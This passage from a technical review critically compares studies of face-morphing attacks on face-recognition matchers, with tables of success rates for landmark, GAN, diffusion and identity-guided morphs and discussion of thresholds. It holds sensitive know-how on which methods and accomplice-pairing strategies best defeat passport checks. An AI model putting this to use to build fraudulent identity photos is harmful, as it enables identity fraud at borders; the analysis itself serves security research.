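Marriott and colleagues compared each morph with the same photographs they had used to make it. At a real gate the camera takes a new picture, which is why Scherhag and colleagues had insisted on separate probe photographs. Marriott and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it pushes the morphs' scores to their maximum, so their figures are more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

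That is reasonable for testing each matcher separately, but not enough for comparing them. A better matcher gives higher genuine scores, which also helps morphs, but not when the probe is the source photograph itself, because any matcher gives a photograph a perfect score against itself. The experiment therefore measured the effect of moving the threshold but not the effect of higher genuine scores, which is the other half of the geometric argument. With new photographs, the morphs would score lower on both matchers, but the drop would probably be smaller on the newer one. Both comparisons, 1.99% with 0.07% and 1.99% with 2.96%, may therefore make the newer matcher look too good.

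The best results also rest on very few successful morphs. With 5,478 morphs of each kind, a rate of 0.07% means that four succeeded, and 0.00% means that none did. Four successes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.19%, and no successes with a rate of up to about 0.07%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than these ranges suggest, because one person could serve as the accomplice of several others. But even 0.19% is less than a tenth of the older matcher's 1.99%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the improvement.

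The cause is much harder to establish. DeepVisage and ArcFace differ in more than accuracy, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of their other differences. Two matchers are also too few to establish a trend.

The choice of photographs could have biased the result in either direction. Passport portraits are frontal and evenly lit, so they make cleaner morphs than press photographs. But two portraits of the same person also resemble each other more, so an operator could raise the threshold further before the system began rejecting honest travellers.

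The attacks were also fairly weak. Marriott and colleagues used no landmark morphs, which were the greater danger at the time. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), published the same month, concluded that GAN morphs were not yet a significant threat to modern matchers. In the test by Venkatesh and colleagues, ArcFace had accepted 95.8% of landmark morphs at an FMR of 0.1%.

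That FMR is a hundred times looser than the one in the IDEMIA experiment. At the similarly loose FMRs in European border guidelines and rules, the newer matcher would have accepted at least 2.96% of the midpoint morphs, and perhaps many more. Paulo and colleagues also set their thresholds on LFW. At an FMR of 0.1%, their version of ArcFace accepted 70.8% of morphs made with MIPGAN-II, a later and stronger GAN method. Their morphs came from studio portraits, so the strictness of the threshold explains only part of the difference.

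Three of the four researchers worked for IDEMIA, which had a commercial interest in showing that better matchers are a defence against morphing. Two of the four, Stéphane Gentric and Liming Chen, had helped to design DeepVisage. These ties are a reason for caution, but the researchers reported the result that was unfavourable to the newer matcher and discussed it at length. They describe their matchers only as "based on" DeepVisage and ArcFace, so an outsider who runs the public versions may be testing something slightly different.

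### Do other matchers behave the same way?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but later measurements allow a partial check. They support the claim that a stricter threshold is worthwhile, but cast doubt on whether it can stop nearly every morph while wrongly rejecting few genuine users.

When Apila set EdgeFace's thresholds on the two combined collections of computer-generated faces, tightening the target FMR from 0.1% to 0.001% cut the MMPMR from 41.6% to 0.8% but raised the FNMR on controlled portraits from zero to 2.57%. Marriott and colleagues found the same trade-off, but EdgeFace needed a higher FNMR to reject as many morphs. At an FNMR of 0.55%, EdgeFace still accepted 8.8% of the morphs, and at 0.90% it accepted 5.1%. The newer matcher in the IDEMIA experiment, with an FNMR between those two values, accepted 0.07% of midpoint morphs.

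The comparison is loose, because Apila used landmark morphs and measured the FNMR on a different set of people from those in the morphs. But Apila lists nearly equal published accuracies on LFW, the usual benchmark, of 99.80% for EdgeFace and 99.83% for ArcFace. Two matchers that are almost equally good at telling ordinary faces apart can still appear to have entirely different attack windows at a similar FNMR when they are tested with different morphs and photographs.

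A test with separate probes gave an even less encouraging result. Medvedev and Gonçalves (2024), in *Quadruplet Loss For Improving the Robustness to Face Morphing Attacks*, made 2,142 morphs from photographs taken with a professional camera and compared them with smartphone pictures of the same people. They set every matcher to an FNMR of 1%. Their ordinary matcher, trained without any special defence, accepted 99.9% of StyleGAN morphs when they counted each person's best attempt and 96.8% when they averaged over attempts.

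That matcher was a baseline network they had trained from scratch, and it was probably much less accurate than the best systems of 2024. It also had to match pictures from two quite different cameras, and it needed a low threshold to accept 99% of the genuine pairs. So the result does not refute Marriott and colleagues, but it shows that fixing the FNMR offers no protection by itself. An operator can raise the threshold only if the matcher gives consistently high scores to genuine pairs under the conditions at the gate.

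### The abstract, the conclusion and the advice

Marriott and colleagues write in their abstract that improvements to matchers "do lead to a reduction in the success rate of attacks", provided that operators take morphs into account when they set thresholds. They are more guarded in their conclusion, where they write that such improvements "do not necessarily translate directly to increased robustness". They estimate that, if their simulation was realistic, fewer than 3% of StyleGAN attacks would succeed against a state-of-the-art matcher at a false match rate of 0.001%.

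The two passages do not contradict each other, but the abstract's claim depends on its proviso. Without the proviso, the claim would be false for midpoint morphs, which succeeded more often on the newer matcher at the same FMR. The full claim is true of these two matchers and these two kinds of morph, but the experiment gives little support for extending it to others. The conclusion is closer to the evidence, but its "fewer than 3%" estimate covers only StyleGAN morphs at an FMR far stricter than border rules require, so it is not a general success rate for morphing.

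Later researchers have mostly ignored the favourable half of the result. Medvedev and Gonçalves cite the experiment as a demonstration of the threat, and do so again in *MorphGuard* (2025). *TetraLoss* (2024), a paper on training matchers to resist morphs, describes a "morphing attack paradox" in which a matcher becomes more vulnerable as its ordinary error rates fall. Marriott and colleagues had already shown that whether this happens can depend on which error rate is held fixed.

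The independent *FATE MORPH* tests by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compare matchers at a fixed FMR of 0.01%, the kind of comparison in which the newer matcher did worse on midpoint morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that the miss rates of IDEMIA and other leading developers in those tests have dropped markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little if at all. This does not rule out that their resistance to morphs has improved at a fixed FNMR.

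Based on their results, Marriott and colleagues recommend that operators look at the scores of a set of morphs before choosing a threshold. Operators can meet the usual requirements without doing this. For example, the Entry/Exit System's central matching service must keep its FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. If the rates on LFW carried over to the border, the newer matcher would meet that requirement both at its looser setting, where it accepted 2.96% of midpoint morphs, and at its stricter one, where it accepted 0.07%. An operator who considered only the requirement would have good reason to choose the looser setting, because it turns away fewer people.

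To show the effect of the choice of threshold, Marriott and colleagues plot the MMPMR against the FNMR over a range of thresholds. They prefer this curve to the RMMR, which adds the two rates and so treats one percentage point of successful morphs as being as bad as one of rejected travellers. For midpoint morphs, the RMMR is 2.72% on the older matcher. On the newer one it is 3.21% at the looser setting and 0.80% at the stricter one. Like the MMPMR, the RMMR is therefore worse on the newer matcher at the looser setting and better at the stricter one, but it doesn't show how many honest travellers the stricter setting rejects.

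The recommendation has a weakness, because a set of morphs contains only kinds that somebody has already made. At the same FMR, biometric morphs were more dangerous for the older matcher and midpoint morphs were more dangerous for the newer one. An operator who had tuned the newer matcher with biometric morphs alone would have underestimated the danger from midpoint morphs. An attacker may also use a kind of morph that is in neither set.

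Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2026) argue in *Find the Differences* that the thresholds now in use inherently make matchers vulnerable, and that this explains the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary photographs and resistance to morphs. They propose a threshold that guarantees an upper limit on vulnerability, even to unknown types of morph, instead of one that depends on a particular collection of morphs. An operator would then not need to guess the attacker's method, but would still have to check how many honest travellers the threshold turns away.

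## Laboratory comparisons of matchers on GAN morphs

Marriott and colleagues compared two matchers in detail. Other laboratories ran several existing matchers on the same GAN morphs to see which accepted the most. Nearly all of them fixed the FMR at 0.1%, and a better matcher can look worse in that kind of comparison. They also report little about how well each matcher recognised genuine travellers. Their results disagree sharply, sometimes for what appear to be the same matcher and kind of morph.

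### The first StyleGAN morphs

In April 2020, Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether StyleGAN morphs threaten face recognition as much as landmark morphs do. They selected 140 people from FRGC-V2, a widely used research collection of face photographs, and made 2,500 morphs with each of three methods. The third method, MorGAN, was an earlier GAN whose pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels. They compared the morphs with photographs of the contributors from a different session, using ArcFace and a commercial matcher from the German company Cognitec. At an FMR of 0.1%, the MMPMRs were:

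| Morphs | ArcFace | Cognitec |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 95.8% | 100% |
| StyleGAN | 39.0% | 64.7% |
| MorGAN | 0% | 0% |

Their answer was a clear no, although a method that succeeds 39% or 65% of the time is hardly harmless.

Venkatesh and colleagues attributed Cognitec's higher rates to its accuracy, arguing that a matcher that handles poor photographs well also accepts more morphs. The geometry makes this plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it. Both matchers accepted every genuine pair, so neither was more accurate on these photographs.

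### Why clean pictures fooled fewer matchers

StyleGAN morphs lack the blending marks of landmark morphs, but a convincing face is not necessarily a convincing mixture of two particular people.

The software averages two internal codes, one for each contributor's photograph, as with the midpoint morphs in the IDEMIA experiment. It measures how well each code reproduces its photograph using a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a general image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. A reproduction can score well on this measure and still differ from the original in ways that affect a face matcher's results. The software also never checks whether the finished morph resembles either person.

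Landmark blending is cruder, but it keeps pixels from both photographs. Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022), in *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?*, think matchers pick up these traces of the two faces. A StyleGAN morph contains no original pixels, and they conclude that matchers treat it as a new person. Venkatesh and colleagues add that StyleGAN preserves the geometry of the two faces less well than landmark blending does.

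### Adding identity to the generator

The obvious remedy was to have a matcher check the result while the software was making it. Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *MIPGAN*, did this with a version of ArcFace. Their method starts from the averaged code and adjusts it in 150 steps. One of the quantities it tries to reduce is an identity loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{id}}=\frac{\bigl(1-s(v_1,v_M)\bigr)+\bigl(1-s(v_2,v_M)\bigr)}{2}$$

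Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the embeddings of the two contributors, *v*<sub>M</sub> is the embedding of the morph, and *s* is the cosine score. The target of the search is the ideal morph, as with the biometric morphs in the IDEMIA experiment. For unrelated faces, the score ceiling of 0.71 means the loss cannot fall below about 0.29.

A second term penalises any difference between the two scores. The scores are equal at the exact midpoint, but the generator rarely reaches it, so this term makes it less likely to produce a face that resembles one contributor much more than the other. Two further terms preserve the look and structure of the original photographs. The MIPGAN-I version uses StyleGAN, and MIPGAN-II uses its successor, StyleGAN2.

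Zhang and colleagues again made 2,500 morphs per method from 140 people in FRGC-V2. They tested five matchers, including Cognitec and a second commercial product, from Neurotechnology. These are the MMPMRs for digital images at an FMR of 0.1%, with two landmark methods for comparison:

| Matcher | Landmark I | Landmark II | StyleGAN | MIPGAN-I | MIPGAN-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 100% | 88.7% | 64.7% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
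| ArcFace | 99.7% | 91.8% | 72.8% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| LCNN-29 | 97.2% | 78.4% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| VGGFace2 | 87.6% | 68.1% | 64.9% | 79.6% | 78.3% |
| Neurotechnology | 99.5% | 90.2% | 55.1% | 63.2% | 57.5% |

MIPGAN-I succeeded more often than plain StyleGAN on every matcher, by 30 percentage points on Cognitec, 22 on ArcFace and 8 on Neurotechnology. It also beat Landmark II, which retouches its morphs automatically, on four of the five matchers. Cognitec's gain was larger than ArcFace's, even though a version of ArcFace guided the search. Neurotechnology's small gain illustrates that a face close to the midpoint for one matcher may be far from it for another.

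At this setting, none of the five matchers rejected a genuine pair. The test therefore cannot rank them by accuracy, but it shows that matchers with identical error rates on good portraits can differ widely in how often morphing attacks succeed against them, from 63% to 96% for MIPGAN-I. An operator could probably have raised some of the thresholds without rejecting any genuine pairs in this test. Zhang and colleagues tested only one setting, so their results do not show how many morphs a higher threshold would have stopped.

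The totals also depended on the make-up of the test set, in which two thirds of the people were men. StyleGAN morphs of women succeeded more often than those of men on all five matchers, by as much as 19 points on VGGFace2. Printing and scanning the StyleGAN morphs changed their success rates by about three points or less on four matchers, but cut the rate on Neurotechnology from 55.1% to 36.4%.

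ArcFace's rate for StyleGAN morphs is 39.0% in the earlier paper and 72.8% in the later one. Cognitec's is 64.7% in both, which suggests that the morphs were the same. A different version of ArcFace or a different threshold could explain the discrepancy, which makes Cognitec the more vulnerable of the two in the earlier paper and ArcFace the more vulnerable in the later one.

### Four matchers and two photo collections

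Sarkar and colleagues, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, published their tests in two versions. The first, *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks*, appeared in December 2020. The second, from 2022, added morphs made with the team's variant of MIPGAN-II.

Sarkar and colleagues used sharp, evenly lit portraits of 102 people from the Face Research Lab London set (FRLL) and photographs from FERET, an older and larger collection. With each morphing tool, they made 1,222 morphs from FRLL and 529 from FERET. Three of the matchers, FaceNet, ArcFace and VGG-Face, are neural networks. The fourth, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), is an older statistical method included as a "classical" baseline.

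They tested each morph both as the reference and as the probe. The table gives the MMPMRs at an FMR of 0.1%:

| Morphs | Photographs and role | FaceNet | ArcFace | VGG-Face | ISV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV landmark | FRLL, as reference | 83.3% | 59.8% | 39.7% | 59.8% |
| | FRLL, as probe | 72.0% | 73.8% | 48.6% | 97.8% |
| | FERET, as reference | 41.1% | 34.6% | 22.0% | 44.8% |
| | FERET, as probe | 40.6% | 35.2% | 21.0% | 58.4% |
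| StyleGAN2 | FRLL, as reference | 5.9% | 9.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| | FRLL, as probe | 11.0% | 18.3% | 9.1% | 43.6% |
| | FERET, as reference | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| | FERET, as probe | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| MIPGAN-II variant | FRLL, as reference | 47.2% | 32.0% | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| | FRLL, as probe | 62.7% | 46.5% | 30.4% | 23.7% |
| | FERET, as reference | 32.9% | 26.0% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
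| | FERET, as probe | 32.3% | 25.1% | 13.2% | 9.6% |

Sarkar and colleagues describe the MMPMR as the share of morph attacks that the matcher accepts, but they do not explain how they combined the two contributors' scores, so the figures are best used for comparisons within the table.

Acceptance rates differ greatly between kinds of morph. On FRLL, FaceNet accepted 83.3% of OpenCV morphs as references but only 5.9% of StyleGAN2 morphs, while ArcFace accepted 59.8% and 9.8%. The Idiap team predicted in their 2020 paper that an identity loss might make GAN morphs highly threatening. Zhang and colleagues had already built a method that used one. When the Idiap team added an identity loss, FaceNet's acceptance rate on FRLL rose from 5.9% to 47.2%.

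The MIPGAN-II morphs made by Sarkar and colleagues were still much weaker than the originals by Zhang and colleagues. ArcFace accepted 32.0% of them on FRLL and 26.0% on FERET, compared with 94.2% in the original test. Sarkar and colleagues call the difference "puzzling" and suggest two causes. They used one internal code for the whole generator, whereas Zhang and colleagues apparently used a separate code for each of its 18 layers, which can reproduce a photograph more closely. Sarkar and colleagues also believe that the original generator had been tuned on FRGC-V2, the collection the original test photographs came from.

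A third possible cause is that the Idiap team replaced ArcFace with a VGGFace network in the identity loss. Their morphs were therefore no longer optimized toward ArcFace's midpoint, which might lower ArcFace's rate in particular.

### Morphs as references and as probes

On FRLL, which matcher accepted the most morphs depended on whether the morphs were references or probes. With OpenCV morphs as references, FaceNet accepted many more than ArcFace and ISV, which tied. With OpenCV morphs as probes, ISV accepted nearly all of them, and ArcFace accepted slightly more than FaceNet.

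The differences on FRLL are odd for the three neural networks, which compare embeddings by cosine similarity. This measure is symmetric, so swapping two single images cannot change the score. On FERET, their rates in the two roles are almost equal, differing by at most 2.2 points. The differences on FRLL must therefore come from something other than the swap.

The thresholds are a likely explanation. Sarkar and colleagues set them on the same collections they used for the attacks. For FRLL, they list only 1,984 comparisons between different people when morphs are references and 4,153 when morphs are probes. An FMR of 0.1% allows about two false matches in the first case and four in the second, so a single pair of strangers who look alike could shift the threshold noticeably. FERET's thresholds are much steadier because it has 418,439 comparisons in both roles, which allow about 418 false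 matches.

The researchers average the embeddings of a person's reference images before comparing them with the probe, which may also contribute. Their own explanation is that high-quality originals make morphs more dangerous as probes. This does not fit FaceNet, whose rate for OpenCV morphs on FRLL was lower when the morphs were probes.

The effect of role on ISV looks real, since it also appears on FERET, where the rate for OpenCV morphs rises from 44.8% to 58.4%. ISV builds a statistical model from the reference and calculates how well the probe fits it, rather than comparing two embeddings symmetrically. The 2020 version of the study included another older matcher, based on Gabor filters, which measure edges and textures at many points of the face. On FERET, it accepted 1.3% of StyleGAN2 morphs as references and 40.8% as probes. For matchers like these, results from the passport scenario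 are a poor guide to what happens when somebody holds a morph up to the camera.

### Is the more accurate matcher the more vulnerable?

Both versions of the study conclude that it is. As evidence of ordinary accuracy, they cite published results on LFW:

| Matcher | Accuracy on LFW | OpenCV morphs accepted, FERET references |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 41.1% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 34.6% |
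| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 22.0% |
| ISV | not given | 44.8% |

FaceNet and VGG-Face fit the rule well. FaceNet accepted about 1.5 to 3 times as many landmark and MIPGAN-II morphs as VGG-Face, in both collections and both roles. The only exception is StyleGAN2 morphs on FERET, where VGG-Face accepted slightly more, though both matchers accepted 2% or less.

Including ArcFace makes the pattern much less clear. Its listed accuracy is 0.10 percentage points below FaceNet's, a difference of six pairs of photographs out of the 6,000 in the standard LFW test, which is too small to rank them. Apila's study of EdgeFace lists 99.83% for ArcFace, which would put it ahead of FaceNet.

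The 2023 comparison by Kelly and colleagues shows a clearer difference between ArcFace and FaceNet. ArcFace had the lower FNMR and accepted far more landmark morphs, which fits the rule. In the FERET results, ArcFace accepted fewer landmark morphs than FaceNet but slightly more StyleGAN2 morphs. If the Idiap versions of these matchers differed in accuracy in the same way, the landmark result contradicts the rule. The order of the two matchers therefore depends on the test, even for morphs of the same general kind.

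ISV is a more serious problem for the rule that more accurate matchers accept more morphs. It has no listed accuracy, but a method of its generation is almost certainly less accurate than the neural networks, and it accepted more OpenCV morphs than any of them on FERET. The Gabor matcher accepted even more, 66.6% on FERET and 87.2% on FRLL, the highest rates in either collection. The 2022 version omits the Gabor matcher.

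A likely explanation is that these older matchers rely heavily on local texture, which landmark blending copies from both faces. ISV accepted the fewest MIPGAN-II references, 3.6% on FRLL and 7.3% on FERET. Those morphs contain no original pixels, and the identity loss had optimised them for a neural network's embedding, which ISV does not use. How well a morph works thus depends on whether it preserves the features the matcher measures, and a single accuracy figure does not capture that.

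Even for the neural networks, the study measures accuracy and vulnerability on different photographs. It reports no FNMR for FRLL or FERET, so it is unclear how many honest travellers VGG-Face would have rejected at the thresholds where it accepted fewer morphs. The results support only the narrower claim that VGG-Face accepted fewer morphs than FaceNet at an FMR of 0.1% and was less accurate on LFW.

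### Results that do not agree

The 2020 version also reported very low rates on FRGC-V2, where ArcFace accepted 11.9% of OpenCV morphs and 0.5% of StyleGAN2 morphs as references. *Optimal-Landmark-Guided Image Blending for Face Morphing Attacks* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested the same four matchers as the 2022 version and reports using the pre-trained models, thresholds and morphing pairs of the 2020 study. Its baseline figures for FERET are identical to the earlier ones, but its figures for FRGC-V2 are much higher, with ArcFace accepting 77.0% of OpenCV morphs and 23.9% of StyleGAN2 morphs.

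Four studies therefore report different results for ArcFace on StyleGAN-type morphs of people from FRGC-V2: 0.5%, 23.9%, 39.0% and 72.8%, all nominally at an FMR of 0.1%. Part of the spread comes from differences in the generators and in how the researchers searched for the codes. Those differences cannot explain the gap between 0.5% and 23.9% if the set-ups were as similar as He and colleagues describe. At least one of these two sets of FRGC results probably reflects an error or an unreported difference in method, and neither is a safe basis for ranking matchers.

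In the 2024 results for FRGC-V2, ArcFace accepted more OpenCV morphs than FaceNet (77.0% against 71.1%), the reverse of their order on FERET. VGG-Face again accepted the fewest (61.9%) and ISV the most (96.9%). VGG-Face's low rate and ISV's high rate are more consistent across collections than the order of ArcFace and FaceNet.

### Stronger GAN morphs

The main contribution of He and colleagues was a new attack that combines the strengths of landmark and GAN methods. One network computes a face shape that suits both contributors better than a simple average. A second, trained as a GAN, warps and blends the two photographs to fit that shape, producing morphs that imitate OpenCV's but lack their jagged edges. On FERET, ArcFace accepted 48.4% of the new morphs, compared with 34.6% of OpenCV morphs and 2.4% of StyleGAN2 morphs. The advantage over OpenCV was much smaller on FRGC-V2, at 78.3% against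 77.0%.

*MorCode* (PN, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to preserve identity. Its GAN represents a face as a grid with a code for each small region, rather than as codes for its overall style, so the arrangement and texture of the features survive better. The software mixes the two faces' grids, replaces each entry with the closest one from a learned codebook, and decodes the result into a picture.

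The MorCode study tested 2,526 of its morphs, made from FRGC-V2, on ArcFace and two newer matchers, AdaFace and MagFace. It used a generalised form of MAP, which for one matcher is the share of paired attempts in which both contributors match. At an FMR of 1%, this share was 92.3% for ArcFace, 93.2% for AdaFace and 96.3% for MagFace. On digital images, MorCode did better than all five rival methods, including landmark blending. Printing and scanning weakened the attack at an FMR of 0.1%, apparently by amplifying grain in the pictures.

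PN and colleagues repeat the claim that higher accuracy implies higher vulnerability, citing NIST's tests, but they do not examine it in their own experiment. They chose all three matchers for strong published results and do not compare the matchers' errors on genuine pairs. Their looser setting also accepts 1% of strangers, compared with 0.1% in the other studies.

These attacks make the 2020 conclusion that GAN morphs are weak out of date. The earlier morphs were weak because they were made by averaging codes without regard to identity, a problem newer generators have largely overcome. In 2026, *Arc2Morph* reported an attack potential comparable to that of landmark morphs.

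### Fixing the false non-match rate instead

In *MorFacing*, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2024) built a public benchmark for comparing face recognition models and morphing methods under the same conditions. The benchmark includes ordinary comparisons as well as morphs, so researchers can plot MMPMR against FNMR. Like their earlier test with quadruplet loss, it uses a collection of photos taken with both professional cameras and smartphones.

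In *MorphGuard*, Medvedev and Gonçalves ran the benchmark on their own networks. One network, trained only on genuine photographs, accepted 83.5% of StyleGAN morphs and 88.6% of basic landmark morphs at a threshold set for an FNMR of 1%. It also accepted 84.4% of morphs from a second landmark method, which restores the background of the original portrait. These rates are close together, unlike the Idiap results, which showed a wide gap between GAN and landmark morphs.

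The threshold is probably part of the reason. At an FMR of 0.1%, this network would have rejected 27.7% of the genuine pairs in the benchmark. To reject only 1%, it needed a much lower threshold, which admits weak morphs as well as strong ones. StyleGAN morphs that rarely succeed against a matcher set to an FMR of 0.1% can therefore succeed regularly if an operator lowers the threshold to reject fewer genuine travellers.

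## Tests with diffusion and identity-conditioned morphs

Early GAN morphs often failed because the generator lost part of the contributors' identities. Later diffusion models and identity-conditioned generators lose much less. Diffusion models reproduce photographs more faithfully, and identity-conditioned generators create a face to fit a given face embedding, the same kind of numbers that a matcher compares. By early 2026, morphs from one such generator fooled three leading commercial matchers almost every time in a test with portraits of real people.

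Morph generators improved during the same years as the matchers, and researchers also got better at choosing which two people to morph, so such results alone don't show that newer matchers are more vulnerable.

### The first diffusion morphs

*MorDIFF* encodes each face twice, once for its main features and once for fine detail, before it mixes the two people's codes. In 2023 its developers, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research in Germany, tested 1,000 of these morphs, made from the London portraits that several earlier studies had used. They ran them on two large matchers, ElasticFace and CurricularFace, and on two compact ones for portable devices, PocketNet and MixFaceNet. The table gives each matcher's published accuracy on AgeDB-30, a benchmark with large age gaps between photographs, and its MMPMRs at an FMR of 0.1%:

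| Matcher | Accuracy on AgeDB-30 | OpenCV landmark | MIPGAN-II | MorDIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 98.35% | 98.0% | 77.8% | 94.8% |
| CurricularFace | 98.32% | 98.6% | 83.2% | 96.8% |
| PocketNet | 97.17% | 97.0% | 85.7% | 94.9% |
| MixFaceNet | 96.63% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 95.8% |

The diffusion morphs succeeded clearly more often than the GAN morphs and almost as often as the landmark morphs. The Fraunhofer team's figures do not support its conclusion that the two large, more accurate matchers were more vulnerable than the compact ones, especially at this stricter setting. Of the six kinds of morph the team tested, only the OpenCV morphs succeeded more often on both large matchers than on both compact ones. ElasticFace, which has the highest accuracy in the table, had the lowest MMPMR for four of the six kinds, including the MorDIFF morphs. The differences for the MorDIFF morphs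 are at most two percentage points, too small to show whether more accurate matchers are more or less vulnerable.

A year later, Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *Greedy-DiM*, added a matcher to the diffusion process. At each denoising step, one can calculate the finished face that the model is heading for. Their software compares this predicted face with both contributors, using an ArcFace model, and adjusts the step up to 50 times to improve the match. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances between the predicted face and the two contributors, with distance meaning one minus the cosine score, the software minimises

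$$d_1+d_2+\lvert d_1-d_2\rvert = 2\max(d_1,d_2)$$

The larger distance corresponds to the lower score, so the search raises the lower score, which is the one MMPMR uses.

Blasingame and Liu compared twelve morphing methods on the same 489 pairs of people, again from the London portraits. Four of them show the range at an FMR of 0.1%:

| Morphs | AdaFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|
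| MIPGAN-II | 70.6% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| Diffusion without a matcher (DiM-A) | 92.2% | 90.2% | 93.1% |
| WebMorph landmark | 98.0% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Greedy-DiM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack reached its perfect score after the researchers tuned the search on the same pairs and matchers, but the untuned version already reached about 99% to 100%. Other conditions also favoured the attack. The search used a different ArcFace model from the one under test, but that model shared its network design with all three tested matchers. Each probe was another studio portrait of the contributor with a different expression, which is much easier to match than a live capture at a gate. All three matchers accepted every morph, so the test cannot rank them by their resistance to this attack.

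### Choosing the accomplice

All 489 pairs in that test were people whom ElasticFace had scored as similar. Pairing similar people raises the highest scores a morph can reach. In *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in practice.

They started with 3,337 people from a collection of portraits taken between 2003 and 2007. Their software found the two people with the most similar embeddings, checked that they had the same sex and ethnicity and were at most five years apart in age, removed them from the pool and went on to the next pair. They repeated this with the embeddings of four matchers (ArcFace, MagFace, VGG-Face and DeepFace). For comparison, they made random pairs that passed the same checks. They used each person's earliest photograph in the morph and later ones as probes.

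Kessler and colleagues report the RMMR, and subtracting the FNMR from it gives these approximate MMPMRs for landmark morphs made with the University of Bologna's software, at an FMR of 0.1%:

| Matcher under test | FNMR | Random pairs | Pairs chosen with ArcFace | Pairs chosen with MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.4% | 72% | 95% | 97% |
| ArcFace | 5.1% | 27% | 74% | 67% |
| VGG-Face | 31.8% | 10% | 25% | 26% |
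| DeepFace | 78.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Selecting pairs with MagFace instead of at random raised the MMPMR of the Bologna morphs on ArcFace from 27% to 67% at the same threshold. Good pairs could also make up for weaker software. MIPGAN did worst of the four morphing tools in this study, but its morphs of pairs selected with MagFace reached about 32% on ArcFace, above the 27% for Bologna morphs of random pairs.

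Matchers were also somewhat more vulnerable to pairs selected with their own embeddings, as the ArcFace and MagFace rows show. The pairs in *MorDIFF* were selected with ElasticFace, so ElasticFace's low rates there are more notable.

A real attacker could do better than these figures, because Kessler and colleagues paired as many people as they could, including those with no close lookalike in the collection. An attacker needs only one accomplice who looks similar enough.

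In each column, the more accurate matcher accepted more morphs. Kessler and colleagues call this the "morphing attack paradox". Their study supports it better than *MorDIFF* does because they measured FNMR on the same collection of photographs as the attacks. However, half of the pattern comes from matchers that are too inaccurate to use. DeepFace resisted nearly all the morphs at a setting where it also rejected 78% of genuine pairs. The only realistic comparison is between MagFace and ArcFace.

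The comparison also holds the FMR fixed. The researchers' score plots show only a slight overlap between morphs and genuine pairs on MagFace, so a stricter threshold could sharply reduce its vulnerability. The overlap was larger on ArcFace, where a stricter threshold would reject many more genuine users. MagFace, the more accurate matcher, accepted more morphs at the same FMR but would benefit more from a stricter threshold, much as in the IDEMIA experiment.

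Kessler and colleagues found that two unnamed commercial matchers were the most vulnerable. Most attempts with landmark morphs succeeded, even with random pairs. The scores of morphs and genuine pairs overlapped heavily on both matchers, so Kessler and colleagues did not expect a stricter threshold to solve the problem easily.

This should worry anyone who runs such a product at its recommended setting, but it does not show that accuracy caused the vulnerability. The researchers give no FNMR for the commercial matchers. They set the open-source thresholds on the test collection but used the vendors' recommended thresholds for the two products. A vendor's threshold for an FMR of 0.1% may produce a higher or lower FMR on these faces, so the commercial matchers may have run at a looser setting than the open-source ones.

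### Better pictures at a similar match rate

*StableMorph*, published in November 2025, improved image quality more than match rates. Its developers, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adapt Stable Diffusion to each contributor with one photograph, which takes about 33 minutes, and then average the two sets of adjustments. They also mix the two people's embeddings, taken from ten photographs of each, to steer the generator. Both parts were necessary. Without the embeddings, the generator produced an average face that barely reflected the contributors.

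The StableMorph paper tested its morphs on ArcFace, AdaFace, MagFace and SFace at an FMR of 0.1%, allowing three attempts per contributor. The source photographs were 1,222 pairs from the London portraits and 2,500 from FRGC. The paper compared StableMorph with two landmark methods, both versions of MIPGAN, and MorDIFF, and found its attack potential comparable to theirs. It was slightly lower on the London portraits, and on FRGC it declined less as the number of matchers to fool increased.

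StableMorph's clearest gain was in picture quality. On the London portraits, its morphs averaged 96.5 on a standard measure of sharpness, compared with 95.7 for the genuine photographs and 39.8 for landmark morphs made with the Bologna method. Online passport applications increasingly include automatic quality checks, which may reject a blurry morph before anyone compares it with a face. A generator that produces sharper morphs can therefore be more dangerous even if its MMPMR is no higher.

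Two details of the test may have helped the attack. The pairs were people whom ArcFace scored as similar, and ArcFace was also one of the four matchers. In the study by Kessler and colleagues, this kind of overlap raised success rates. The London collection also had only ten photographs per person, and StableMorph uses ten to extract each identity, so the probes were presumably among the photographs used to make the morph.

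The developers used one generic text prompt for every pair, and the generator sometimes added an unwanted accessory or a hand in front of the face, which probably also hurt the method's results. An attacker who needs a single passport photo can adjust the prompt, generate many candidates at about a minute each and keep the best.

### Arc2Morph and commercial matchers

*Arc2Morph*, by researchers at the University of Bologna, appeared in February 2026. The software extracts an ArcFace embedding for each contributor, converts each embedding into the code that controls the Arc2Face generator, and mixes the two codes. It copies the pose and expression from one contributor's photograph and replaces the background with plain white, as passport rules require.

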